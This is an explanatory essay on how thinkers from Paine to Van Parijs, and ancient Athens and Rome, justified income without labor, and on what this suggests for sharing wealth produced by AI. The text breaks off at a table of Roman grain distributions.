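# How Societies Have Justified Income Without Labor, and What This Suggests for Wealth Produced by AI

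## What does it mean for income to come without work, and why does AI raise the question?

Unearned income is income people receive without working, whether from property, from the state or as a gift. The term implies no blame. Many societies have supported large groups this way. The Roman state gave grain to citizens, Japanese lords paid samurai families a hereditary stipend (a regular payment attached to rank), and English parishes kept paupers alive. Oil monarchies on the Persian Gulf now support citizens whom they barely tax. Residents of Alaska receive a yearly payment of around $1,000 from a fund the state built from oil and mining.

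Defenders of each of these arrangements gave reasons why the recipients should have the money, and most of the arrangements also had critics. Progress in artificial intelligence has revived the argument. If AI systems came to do most of the work in an economy, most people would have to live on unearned income or have no income.

### Where income comes from now

Labor income is pay for work, including wages, salaries and benefits such as an employer's contribution to health insurance. Property income is what people receive because they own something, such as interest on savings, company profits paid to shareholders, and rent from tenants. A transfer is a payment for which the recipient gives nothing in return at the time, such as a state pension.

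The United States, a rich country with a reputation for valuing work, already has a mixture of all three. In *Personal Income and Outlays, January 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported the following annual rates of personal income. The shares are percentages of total income before the government deducts social insurance contributions.

| Source of income | Trillions of dollars a year | Share |
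|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 16.1 | 56% |
| Income of the self-employed and business partners | 2.1 | 7% |
| Interest, shareholders' dividends and rental income | 5.4 | 19% |
| Transfers | 5.1 | 18% |

So about 37 cents of every dollar came from property or transfers. The figure is rough. A self-employed plumber's income includes both pay for work and a return on the van and tools. Some of the rental income is notional, because statisticians credit homeowners with the rent they save by living in their own houses. Recipients never handle much of the transfer money, because Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programs for older and poorer Americans, pay $2.3 trillion a year directly to hospitals and doctors. Unemployment insurance, perhaps the first example people think of when they discuss paying those without jobs, makes up less than one percent of transfers.

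Children do not appear in the table. The accounts record their food and housing as their parents' spending, but children receive this support for years without working. Many adults do not work either. In 2025, only 62.6 percent of Americans aged sixteen and over had a job or were looking for one, according to the baseline in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists and other forecasters.

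People can disagree about whether all of this is "unearned." A retired nurse who draws Social Security, the American state pension, does no work for this month's payment. But she paid contributions out of her wages for forty years, and she will probably say that she earned it. Arguments about income without labor are often about whether a payment is a gift or something the recipient is owed.

### Rent

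Economists use the word "rent" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean income from controlling something scarce, such as land or oil, beyond what it costs to bring it into use.

Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel. One field costs $20 a barrel to find, drill and pump, including an ordinary profit for the drilling company. A more difficult field costs $70. Buyers want the oil from both, so the price has to stay at $70 or the difficult field will close. The easy field therefore earns $50 a barrel in rent, while the difficult field earns none. The easy field's owner did nothing to produce that $50 except own the land. A government could take $45 of it and the field would still produce oil, because the owner would still earn $5 a barrel more than by closing it.

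This makes rent an attractive way of paying people who do not work. Whoever collects it can give it away without reducing production. But governments do misjudge costs, and a tax that cuts into the ordinary profit will stop the drilling.

### Why AI raises the question

AI agents are programs that carry out a job over many steps, using a computer as an office worker would. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added far longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that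 the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Agents do better at coding, where software can check the result, than at work where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America also reported. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Agents do better on tests than in office work partly because the tests often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye noted in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

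When a firm replaces an employee with an AI agent, the money it spent on wages goes to whoever supplies the agent and its computers, stays in the firm as profit, or reaches customers as lower prices. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the limit of this process, an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, every task that growth depends on is eventually automated. After that, output grows because people add computing power, and no employer will pay a worker more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. Wages stay above zero, and on average end up higher than before AI, but they stop rising with output. Labor's share of national income therefore shrinks toward zero, and the rest goes to owners, mostly of computing power. For example, if output grew from 100 to 1,000 while total wages rose from 55 to 70, workers would be better off,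 but their share would fall from 55 percent to 7 percent.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same direction of change with a less extreme model. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace people. More AI lowers labor's share of income when the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers the wage itself only when the elasticity is above about 3. Under the paper's central assumptions, ten percent more AI raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, so labor's share of income falls even though workers earn more.

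It is harder to say which owners would gain. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, modeled an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply, such as well-placed land. In the simplest case, land rent equals the economy's total resources minus what people spend on the automated good. With resources of 100 and spending of 40, rent is 60. If automation cuts that spending to 20, rent rises to 80. But if low prices lead people to buy so much more that spending rises to 50, rent falls to 50. Likewise, owners of computing hardware keep earning rent only while its capacity limits what people can have. Song assumed competitive markets, so the model rules out profits that a monopoly could keep. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that AI will produce a large rent to share out.

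### What economists disagree about

Economists disagree about whether AI will replace much human labor, and about how fast, but labor's share of American income has fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production, in the third quarter of 2026. The last full year below half was 1929, at 49.5 percent, according to official data in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) uses a different measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, and puts labor's share at 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the preceding year, hourly pay in those businesses rose 1.0 percent after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1 percent, so workers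 earned more per hour but received a smaller share of what they produced.

Most of this should not be attributed to AI. Employees' share of gross domestic income had already fallen from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent by the third quarter of 2025, as Axios reported in *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated the decline from 2001, long before AI agents were available, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The think tank ITIF also objects that some of the income that did not go to workers went to homeowners, which would make the problem more a housing shortage than a problem with pay. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68 percent, while rental income, much of it notional, rose 92 percent.

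Evidence on jobs gives the skeptics more support. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labor market in July 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). In October the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests one explanation, that AI may take over many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. But Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could now handle much of the council's analytical work. If he is right, the effect on jobs may still be coming.

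The 69 economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress, in which by 2030 AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that case, their median forecast was that the share of adults in the labor force would fall to 55 percent by 2050, still a majority, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs. The richest tenth would own 80 percent of the country's wealth, a level last seen in 1939. In the future they thought most likely, the economists expected growth and employment to stay fairly close to past trends.

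The survey closed in February 2026, and its assumptions may underestimate how fast AI will improve. Its "moderate" scenario for 2030 includes coding tasks that would take a person five days, or about 40 working hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, the pace METR first charted, even a model limited to one-hour tasks would reach 40-hour tasks in less than two years. But faster progress would not settle the economists' disagreement, which was mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive.

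### Money, standing and power

If wages did shrink, governments might try to make up the loss from the AI surplus, the output and profit that AI produces beyond its costs. Politicians and AI executives have already proposed public funds to do this, though Prospect, a British magazine, doubted that an AI boom could replace even a small fraction of the almost $12 trillion that American workers earned in 2024. If the money were enough, people could pay for food and housing, but three other things would remain uncertain.

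Legitimacy is the acceptance of an arrangement as rightful, both by those who pay for it and by those who benefit. Status is the esteem a person or group receives from others. Political voice is the power to influence government by voting, representation, protest or bargaining. Paid work tends to provide some of each. Few people question a worker's right to a wage, a job brings some respect, and workers can strike.

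Income that doesn't come from a wage may not bring respect, political power, or a secure claim to keep receiving it. A parish might feed a pauper whom the neighbors despised. A Gulf monarchy can pay its citizens well but give them no way to remove the government. French nobles before 1789 had both rank and influence, but lost their privileges when enough other people stopped believing in their right to them. Children have an undisputed claim to be supported, but they can't vote. We therefore can't judge a payment only by how generous it was or how long it lasted. Some writers fear that a government living on AI revenue would neglect its citizens, and a generous payment alone would not address that fear.

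Five questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a Roman grain list and an oil fund:

1. Where did the surplus come from? It might be conquest, the labor of tenants or slaves, taxes on neighbors, or a rent from the ground. Those who produced it may want it back.
2. On what ground did the recipients claim it? They might appeal to birth, past service, need, or a share in common property.
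3. Who counted as a member? Every arrangement has a membership rule, which decides who is entitled to a share, and it usually leaves out people who live and work in the same place.
4. What did others expect in return? The principle of reciprocity holds that those who share in the fruits of cooperation should contribute if they can, though the contribution may be military service, good behavior or loyalty instead of work.
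5. What say did the recipients have, both over the payment and over the government that made it?

Social Security is a familiar case to which the questions apply. The money comes mainly from current workers and their employers. Retirees claim it based on their own past work and contributions. The program covers people who paid in for long enough, disabled workers, and the survivors of workers who have died. Nothing more is expected of people once they retire. They can vote, and they object when politicians propose cutting the benefit. Much of the program's strength comes from retirees' claim that they have already paid, a claim that someone who had never worked because of AI could not make.

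## What reasons have been given for paying people who do not work?

Since the 1790s, writers have mostly justified an income for people who have never worked by appealing to common ownership of the earth, the knowledge each generation inherits, or freedom. Critics answer that people who could work but choose not to would be living off those who do.

### Common ownership of the earth

Paine, in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet of 1797, made the best-known case for common ownership. Thomas Paine had already written in support of the American and French revolutions, and he addressed this plan to the French legislature. His argument runs as follows:

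1. The earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Nobody made it, so nobody had a right to own part of it forever.
2. Cultivation raised the value of land about tenfold, and that added value rightly belongs to the people who created it, or who inherited or bought it from them.
3. Nobody could separate the improvement from the soil beneath it, so cultivators came to own both.
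4. Everyone else lost a natural inheritance and received nothing in exchange.
5. Landowners therefore owe the community a "ground-rent" for the soil, though not for the improvement.

Paine also held that nobody born into a civilized society should be worse off than if they had been born before civilization began. He thought millions of Europeans were worse off, both by that standard and compared with the Indians of North America. On its own, this principle would justify payments only to the poor. The argument from lost property also covers the rich, because they too lost their share of the common earth. Paine's plan therefore paid everyone, and he insisted that the money was "not charity but a right."

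Paine proposed paying each person £15 at the age of twenty-one and £10 a year from fifty onward. The money would come from a tenth of every estate, plus about another tenth where there were no direct heirs. Paine used Prime Minister William Pitt's estimate that England's property was worth £1.3 billion, and assumed that all of it passed to new owners by death about once every thirty years, so that £43.3 million would be inherited each year.

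| Paine's yearly budget for England | Pounds |
|---|---|
| From £30 million passing to direct heirs, at 10% | 3,000,000 |
| From £13.3 million passing to others, at 20% | 2,666,666 |
| To 400,000 people over fifty, £10 each | −4,000,000 |
| To 90,000 people turning twenty-one, £15 each | −1,350,000 |
| Left for blind and disabled people under fifty | 316,666 |

Paine's basic tenth works much like a rent. If the community's share of England was worth £130 million, the £4.3 million a year that the tenth would raise was a 3.3 percent charge on that share. But Paine proposed to levy it on all property, while his claim that cultivation had increased value tenfold applied only to land. For other wealth, he argued that a person alone on an island could never become rich, so anyone who does become rich owes society part of the gain. He never explained why that part should also be a tenth.

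Paine's plan would not have let a healthy adult live without working, since it paid nothing between twenty-one and fifty. He expected a young couple to spend their £30 on a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. He also warned owners who did not care about justice that poor people were losing their reverence for wealth, and that property would be safe only when everyone gained from it. He objected to the French constitution's requirement that voters pay a tax, because he thought the right to vote should not depend on property at all.

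Paine's first premise, that the earth originally belonged to everybody, is the easiest to attack. If it belonged to nobody, the first farmers took nothing from anyone. Even common ownership may not entitle people to an income. Allègre (2025), in *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?*, argues that an equal share in natural resources is a right to use them, not a right to the proceeds when somebody else uses them. For instance, villagers with a right to graze sheep on a common are not usually paid if they keep no sheep. Paine would presumably reply that the common no longer exists, and that people who can no longer use the land should receive its value instead. Alaska's oil payments draw on similar reasoning.

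Thomas Spence, a London radical who had been publishing his own land plan for more than twenty years, thought Paine had conceded nearly everything to the landlords. In *The Rights of Infants*, Spence (1797) called Paine's sums "poor, beggarly stipends" and pointed out that laborers had improved the land by digging and building, while their families bought the produce and paid the rents. If all the working people left the country, he argued, the fields would go back to wilderness and the landlords would have to hunt for their food. He concluded that landlords could not claim nine-tenths of the land's value as their own improvement.

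Spence proposed instead to transfer all land and buildings to the parishes at once. A committee of women in each parish would collect the rents and let farms to the highest bidder on seven-year leases, because, Spence's female narrator explains, the men had neglected the job. The rents would replace all taxes and pay for streets, repairs and officials. The parish would divide the rest, which Spence expected to be about two-thirds of the rent, equally every quarter among all its inhabitants, including day-old babies. This was a dividend, a regular equal payment to every member of a community from wealth held to be common. On a farm that rented for £100 a year, the public would receive £10 under Paine's reasoning and the whole £100 under Spence's, with about £67 to share out.

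Spence had the stronger argument about who did the work, but that argument does not by itself justify an equal share for every baby. If labor creates the claim, those who labored most should get the most. To justify equal shares, he returned to Paine's premise and described each share as payment for the common land people had given up so that farmers could cultivate it.

### An inheritance of knowledge

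By the twentieth century land no longer looked like the main source of wealth. In *Social Credit* (1924), the British engineer C. H. Douglas gave a chapter to what he called the "cultural heritage." He counted buildings and tools as capital, but considered the knowledge and organization needed to use them more important. He also wrote of an "unearned increment of association," the extra output people get by working together. He claimed that these two factors were growing so fast that the others were becoming negligible (quoted in The People's Credit, *A Summary of Heydorn's Social Credit Economics*). Because no living person had created this inheritance, he wanted every citizen to draw a dividend from it.

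Douglas had a further reason to separate income from work. In *Social Credit*, he argued that people had been using energy from outside their own bodies since the first steam engine, and that the production of food, clothing and shelter could now become "semi-automatic," like breathing. He saw wages as a reward, which motivates only people who lack something. An economy that relies on rewards, he reasoned, therefore has to keep goods scarce even when it could produce plenty. Douglas preferred to think of money as a railway ticket. If a train has empty seats, it makes no sense to turn passengers away because the office has run out of tickets.

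According to doc.surf's *Social credit*, most economists and bankers rejected the monetary theory that Douglas built on this, and John Maynard Keynes discussed it but preferred his own explanation of why demand falls short. Even if Douglas was wrong about money, he could still be right that much of today's output depends on the work of earlier generations.

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *UBI and Flat Tax* (Boston Review, 2000) that "social capital" must produce at least about 90 percent of income in a country like the United States. For Simon, social capital included stored knowledge, skill in organizing and governing, and access to useful relationships. He started from the income gap between rich and poor countries, which he said was too large for laziness to explain. Rich countries have more resources per person, he argued,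 and the most important of these is social capital.

Simon guessed that people had really earned only 10 percent of their income, so one could defend a flat income tax of 90 percent on moral grounds. He suggested that 70 percent would be enough. Half of the revenue would cover all government programs, and the other half would pay every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30 percent of their income, three times what he guessed they had earned.

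Simon's 90 percent is a rough inference, and it depends on which countries one compares. Suppose equally able and hardworking people earn $4,000 in a poor country and $40,000 in a rich one. Nine-tenths of the higher income then depends on where they live. At a ratio of five to one, the share would be 80 percent, and at twenty to one it would be 95 percent. The figure may even be too low, because people in poor countries also inherit farming, writing and medicine. But part of the gap comes from machines and schooling that living people saved for.

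A bigger difficulty is that knowledge and labor produce things together. Output would fall by 90 percent without the inherited knowledge, and in Simon's day it would have fallen by nearly 100 percent without the workers. These figures can't both be shares of one total, because they add up to more than 100 percent. The comparison between countries shows how much workers depend on their inheritance, but not how to divide the product between the two. Part of the inheritance also depends on people working now, since engineering knowledge is useless unless people teach and learn it, and courts need working judges. Some of what Simon credited to social capital is therefore the current work of other people, who might want to be paid for it.

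Another difficulty with Simon's argument is that his evidence came from differences between countries, yet he would have paid the money only to the inhabitants of one. If an American owes most of her income to knowledge she did not create, it isn't obvious why only other Americans should inherit it. Simon set the question aside, though he noted that exporting knowledge would be a cheap way to share it.

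Knowledge also differs from land, because an engineer who uses calculus leaves just as much of it for others, while a farmer who fences a field keeps everyone else out. Paine's case for compensation therefore does not apply directly to knowledge. Simon had a stronger argument when he wrote that societies give some members better access than others to what all have inherited. That could justify taxing those with the best access, but it does not support a figure as precise as 90 percent. It supports the more modest conclusion that workers and owners cannot claim to have produced all of their income by themselves.

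### Freedom, and the rent in a good job

Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, endorsed Simon's view of income but started from a principle about freedom. In *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* (2000), he wrote that justice requires society to make the "real freedom" of the least free person as large as possible. Real freedom means having both the permission and the resources to do what one might want to do. A woman who may legally leave a bad employer, but would go hungry if she did, has the permission without the resources. Van Parijs therefore favored the highest universal basic income that an economy could sustain. Such an income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work condition.

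The money would come from what Van Parijs called external assets. Widerquist's *Who Exploits Who* describes these as things with monetary value that nobody alive created, such as land, natural resources and the products of past generations. Van Parijs also included jobs, to some extent.

The argument about jobs is that part of a good wage is what economists call rent, meaning pay beyond what is needed to fill the post. Employers often pay this extra because better-paid staff work harder and are less likely to quit. Suppose a job pays $30 an hour and equally capable people outside the firm would gladly do it for $24. The employee gets $24 for the work and another $6 for having the job. On this view, a tax on the $6 is a fee for a lucky opportunity, and everyone should share the proceeds, including those who missed out.

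Van Parijs usually argues for handing out the proceeds with no conditions through the example of two characters, Crazy, who wants a high income and will work hard for it, and Lazy, who prefers free time. If they inherit a field together and the state gives all of it to Crazy, the state has favored one way of living over the other. If the field is divided equally, Lazy can rent his half to Crazy and live modestly on the rent, and Crazy still ends up richer than Lazy.

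Robert van der Veen and Loek Groot, who share much of this outlook, suggested that the state could instead distribute packages combining income with work that everyone can do. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, replied that the state could equally well pay people according to how often they prayed or jumped on one foot. The comparison is unfair, because cleaning a hospital benefits other people and jumping on one foot does not. But it shows how far Van Parijs takes neutrality, since he would have the state treat paid work as one way among others to spend a life.

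### The reciprocity objection

Many people find the idea of a basic income hard to accept. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, responded to an early version of the proposal in 1986 by appealing to a widely held idea of justice: "It is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others." He thought most workers would rightly see a basic income as the lazy exploiting the industrious. Voters do tend to ask whether a recipient deserves help.

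People who make this objection often use surfers as their example. *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) traces the example to a 1988 footnote by John Rawls, the most influential political philosopher of the period, who wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no claim on public funds. Rawls reasoned that if society counts leisure as a good, the surfer already has a working day's worth of extra leisure, which offsets the income he lacks. Van Parijs answered in 1991 with an article titled "Why Surfers Should Be Fed."

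In *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income* (1997), the British political theorist Stuart White developed the complaint into a full argument based on the principle of reciprocity. He argued that people who can contribute but choose not to would be free-riding on working citizens if they received a substantial basic income, and in that sense exploiting them. Calling the money a share of external assets does not remove the problem, he argued, because much of it would still come from other people's work.

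According to Widerquist's *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, White conceded that income from natural resources and past wealth largely escapes his objection. He objected to payments drawn from the value of jobs, which, unlike bequests, yield nothing until somebody does the work. One could answer that an oil field also yields nothing until somebody drills, and that we can still find its rent by subtracting the driller's wage. The same subtraction gives $6 in the example above. But then it matters who has lost the $6. An unemployed person who wants the job and can't get it has a reason to ask for compensation that the surfer, who would have turned the job down, does not.

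Van Donselaar, another critic, examined whether the surfer might have some other claim, perhaps for a contribution or for tolerating other people's use of resources. He would give people equal opportunities to work with resources rather than equal incomes from owning them. In the field example, Lazy could farm his half, but if he never meant to farm it, he could not charge Crazy for using it.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue that even supporters of reciprocity should accept a modest basic income, because officials cannot reliably tell who is unable to work from who is unwilling, and because a rule that counts only paid work ignores care at home, most of it done by women. To defend a generous basic income, they distinguish two kinds of justice. They accept that people who eat a family dinner or enjoy a street party should help with it, because it is a joint project. But they argue that before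 any project starts, people should get fair shares of what nobody created, with no duty to contribute in return. They admit that the distinction needs refining, since production for the market also looks like a joint project. If it is one, much of the income they want to distribute would come with a duty to contribute.

The objection also applies to people who can live off their property, though its supporters rarely mention them. *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income* points out that people who own enough property never have to choose between work and hunger, so a society that applies "no work, no food" only to the poor is not practicing reciprocity. White agreed that the duty to contribute applies to everyone. The Citizen's Income Trust's review of his 2003 book *The Civic Minimum* reports that he would allow a work requirement only if it also applied to the able-bodied rich, and that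 he counted care-giving as a contribution.

White later softened his position in *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*. He combined the argument from inherited assets with two others, about the balance of fairness and the balance of reciprocity in society as a whole, and found that together they made a "powerful reply" to the exploitation charge. He still thought justice might supply other reasons for attaching conditions. By then the two sides were closer than the example of the surfers suggests. Both could accept an unconditional payment from natural resources and inherited wealth, and they disagreed mainly about income that depends on people now at work.

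### If nobody's labor is needed

If machines did all the work, including designing and repairing other machines, Elster's complaint would lose its main premise, because a person without a job would not be living off anyone's labor. White's duty to share the work would no longer apply either, since in the Citizen's Income Trust's account it holds only if work must be done to provide the income. Rawls's surfers would have no more free time than anyone else, so they would have no extra leisure to count against their income.

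Another version of the objection rules out slightly less. Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, treats reciprocity as a limit on what people owe each other, so I need not share fairly with someone who refuses to share fairly with me. But someone who would help if anyone needed it has not refused, so this limit does not apply to them.

An economy would reach that point gradually, if at all. While some unpleasant jobs remained, the people doing them could fairly resent a neighbor who never took a turn. They would have less reason to if the neighbor's income came entirely from taxes on machine owners.

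If jobs disappeared, job rents would too, and Van Parijs would lose part of his tax base, though his principle would not change. He and Vanderborght stated that their case did not depend on robots taking people's jobs. It would arguably be stronger if robots did take them, because nobody could then gain freedom by earning a wage. Allègre's right of use would become nearly worthless, because permission to dig a field by hand means little when machines farm the next one for almost nothing.

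Paine's claim to the soil never depended on labor, so it would still hold if AI did the work, but it might not raise much money. He left improvements to whoever made, inherited or bought them, and nearly all of a data center's value comes from improvements. The public could charge for the site and the minerals. To claim more, it would need his looser argument that all wealth owes something to society, or Simon's version of it, and neither argument specifies how much. The opponents would be owners, who could not complain that idlers were living off their labor but could say that they had put up the money and taken the risk. Simon's comparison of countries gives no way to measure what they deserve for that.

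Spence's reply to Paine would be weakened most if machines did the work. Laborers could still point to what their ancestors had built, but not to any new improvements of their own. Spence also imagined the working people leaving the country together, so that the landlords had to hunt for their food. If machines did the farming, the landlords would lose tenants but still have their usual crops.

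## How did Athens and Rome share public wealth among their citizens?

Long before Paine, citizens of Athens and Rome claimed a share of public wealth because, they held, it already belonged to them. Athens paid citizens mainly for taking part in government, while Rome supplied grain to citizens living in the capital. Neither city usually required recipients to be poor, and both relied on the work of outsiders who had no right to a share. But poor Athenians controlled the government that paid them, while Romans kept receiving grain for centuries after their votes had lost any political effect.

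### Ten drachmas or a fleet

Around 483 BC the silver mines at Laurion, south-east of Athens, brought the city an unusually large sum. Herodotus, in *Histories*, reports that the Athenians planned to share it out at ten drachmas each, until the politician Themistocles persuaded them to build two hundred warships instead, for a war with the nearby island of Aegina. They never used the ships against Aegina, but three years later the fleet helped defeat a Persian invasion at Salamis.

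Aristotle, or perhaps one of his students, told the story differently in a history of the Athenian constitution. In this version the mines yielded a hundred talents, and Themistocles refused to say what he wanted the money for. He had the city lend a talent to each of its hundred richest men, who would have to repay it if the people disliked the result. Each man used the loan to build a ship. A talent was 6,000 drachmas, so the money for each ship could have given 600 citizens their ten drachmas. If there were about 30,000 citizens, the handout would have used fifty talents, or half the money.

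Plutarch writes in *Life of Themistocles* that the Athenians were used to dividing the revenue from the mines. If so, they already had a dividend and voted to give it up. But Plutarch lived more than five centuries later, and Herodotus mentions only a single proposal to divide the money.

Poor Athenians had helped to pay for the fleet by giving up ten drachmas each, and the fleet became their best argument for a share of power. Each ship needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens. The *Constitution of the Athenians* is an anonymous work by a writer whom modern scholars call the Old Oligarch. He probably wrote it between 446 and 424 BC, according to *The Old Oligarch* (2012). He considered the poor ignorant and wicked, yet he thought it right for them to have more than the rich, because "it is the people who man the ships." Since he opposed democracy, his admission is good evidence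 that the argument was hard to resist. Aristotle, who was also critical of democracy, thought that sea power had given the masses the confidence to take over the government.

### Pay for taking part

Poor citizens could use that power only if they could afford to leave their work. In the mid-fifth century BC, the democratic leader Pericles introduced pay for jurors. Aristotle says he did it to compete with Cimon, a rich rival who fed his neighbors every day and left his orchards unfenced so that anyone could take the fruit. Pericles could not match this with his own money, so an adviser suggested that he "make gifts to the people from their own property." Jurors received public money under a public rule, so unlike Cimon's guests, they did not depend on a rich man's goodwill.

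By the 320s BC Athens had a range of such payments, which Aristotle lists. There were six obols in a drachma.

| Recipient | Payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Juror | 3 obols a day | Hear the case and vote |
| Member of the governing council | 5 obols a day | Serve, after selection by lot |
| Citizen at the assembly | 6 obols, or 9 for a principal meeting | Attend |
| Disabled person | 2 obols a day | Be unable to work and own less than 300 drachmas |

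Only the disabled had to show need, but the city enforced the other conditions strictly. For example, a juror received a brass token marked with a 3 when he voted, and he had to hand it in to get his three obols.

Assembly pay was too little to live on. The assembly met forty times a year, and a citizen who attended every meeting earned 45 drachmas. *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens* (2021) notes that contemporaries thought three obols a day enough to maintain a person. That comes to about 180 drachmas a year. Aristotle believed that citizens needed leisure to govern, and the pay gave poor men a few days of it.

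Athens introduced assembly pay of one obol around 400 BC because too few people were turning up. Assembly pay later rose faster than prices, while jury pay stayed at three obols. *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay* attributes the difference to politicians of the 330s and 320s, who wanted to fill a newly enlarged meeting place with citizens as a public display of democracy while it was under threat. Juries could not provide such a large display. If this is right, the level of pay depended partly on what politicians wanted from the recipients.

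Athens defined citizenship narrowly. In 451 BC, on Pericles' proposal, the Athenians restricted it to people with two citizen parents. When a young man turned eighteen, the men of his district voted on whether he qualified. If they decided he was not free-born, he could appeal to a court, but if he lost, the state sold him as a slave. Women of citizen birth could not sit on juries or in the assembly, so they could not earn the pay for either. The Old Oligarch wrote that the city also needed its resident foreigners for the fleet. But rowing did not earn them a vote, so service strengthened a man's claim to public wealth only if he was already a citizen.

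### The festival fund

One Athenian payment required no service. The theoric fund gave citizens money at the great festivals, originally to buy theater tickets. From 355 BC it also received whatever surplus the state had left in peacetime. A later summary of the law says that anyone who proposed moving the fund's money to the army could be put to death. Hansen (1976), in *The Theoric Fund and the graphe paranomon against Apollodorus*, accepts that this law existed. (A *graphe paranomon* was a prosecution for making an unlawful proposal.)

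The orator Demosthenes attacked the payments in 349 or 348 BC, when Philip of Macedon was threatening Athens' allies. In *Olynthiac 3*, he told the assembly that the people had once controlled the politicians. Now, he said, the politicians kept the people "tame" with festival money, and the people even thanked them for money that already belonged to the people. He compared the payments to a doctor's diet that neither restores the patient's strength nor lets him die.

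Demosthenes wanted citizens to go on receiving about as much public money as before, but in return for service in the army, in the courts or, for men too old to fight, in supervising necessary work. This was an early form of the reciprocity objection, though Demosthenes accepted that the money belonged to the people.

His claim that the payments had made citizens submissive is doubtful. In 348 a councilor named Apollodorus proposed that the assembly decide whether the surplus should go to festivals or to war. According to a speech by one of his allies, nobody voted against spending it on the war. An opponent then prosecuted Apollodorus, and a jury overturned the decree and fined him a talent. Hansen points out that the fund probably also received a fixed yearly grant, so the voters had not offered to give up all their festival money. But about ten years later Demosthenes persuaded them to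 transfer all of it to the war against Philip, which may have been too late but shows that they were still able to give it up.

Modern research on the Athenian budget also weakens Demosthenes' case. In *Public Spending and Democracy in Classical Athens*, Pritchard argues that voters fully controlled public spending and knew what each proposal would cost. Pritchard (2018) found that the armed forces were by far the largest expense from 430 to 350 BC. That period ends just before Demosthenes spoke, so the finding does not settle whether Athens was neglecting its defenses at that moment, but it makes it hard to believe that decades of public payments had left the Athenians unwilling to pay for war.

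### Grain for Roman citizens

In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, a tribune (an official elected to protect ordinary citizens), carried a law under which the Roman state sold grain every month, at a fixed, subsidized price, to any citizen in the city. Garnsey and Rathbone (1985), in *The Background to the Grain Law of Gaius Gracchus*, stress that buyers did not have to be poor. Their evidence includes Cicero's story about Piso, a senator who had led the opposition to the law. Piso was entitled to the grain, and once the law passed he sarcastically joined the queue to collect his share of what he considered his own property.

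Defenders of the law also appealed to common property. The later historian Florus asked what could be fairer than for a people in need to live from its own treasury, and Garnsey and Rathbone think he was echoing Gracchus. They also identify a practical reason for the law, which is that Rome had suffered several food shortages in the previous two decades. In about 129, an official had to arrange a shipment from northern Greece, where he happened to have contacts. Gracchus built public granaries and made the supply regular. Citizens then depended less on politicians who obtained grain to win popularity, much as jury pay had made Athenians less dependent on men like Cimon.

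Hostile writers claimed that the law emptied the treasury and made the people lazy. As late as 1902, *Roman Africa* called the distributions "pauperising" and blamed them for attracting idle people to the capital. The size of the ration makes the charge of idleness unconvincing. It was probably five modii a month, about 33 kilograms, which would feed two people but not three. Recipients still needed money for rent, clothes and other food, and under Gracchus they had to pay for the grain too. Garnsey and Rathbone note that the very poorest still depended on charity from the rich.

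Later politicians changed the terms repeatedly:

| Date | Who could receive grain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 123 BC, Gaius Gracchus | Citizens living in Rome | Subsidized |
| About 73 BC | Roughly 40,000 citizens | Subsidized |
| 58 BC, the tribune Clodius | Citizens living in Rome, 320,000 by 46 BC | Free |
| 46 BC, Julius Caesar | A list of 150,000 | Free |
| 2 BC, Augustus | A list of about 200,000 | Free |

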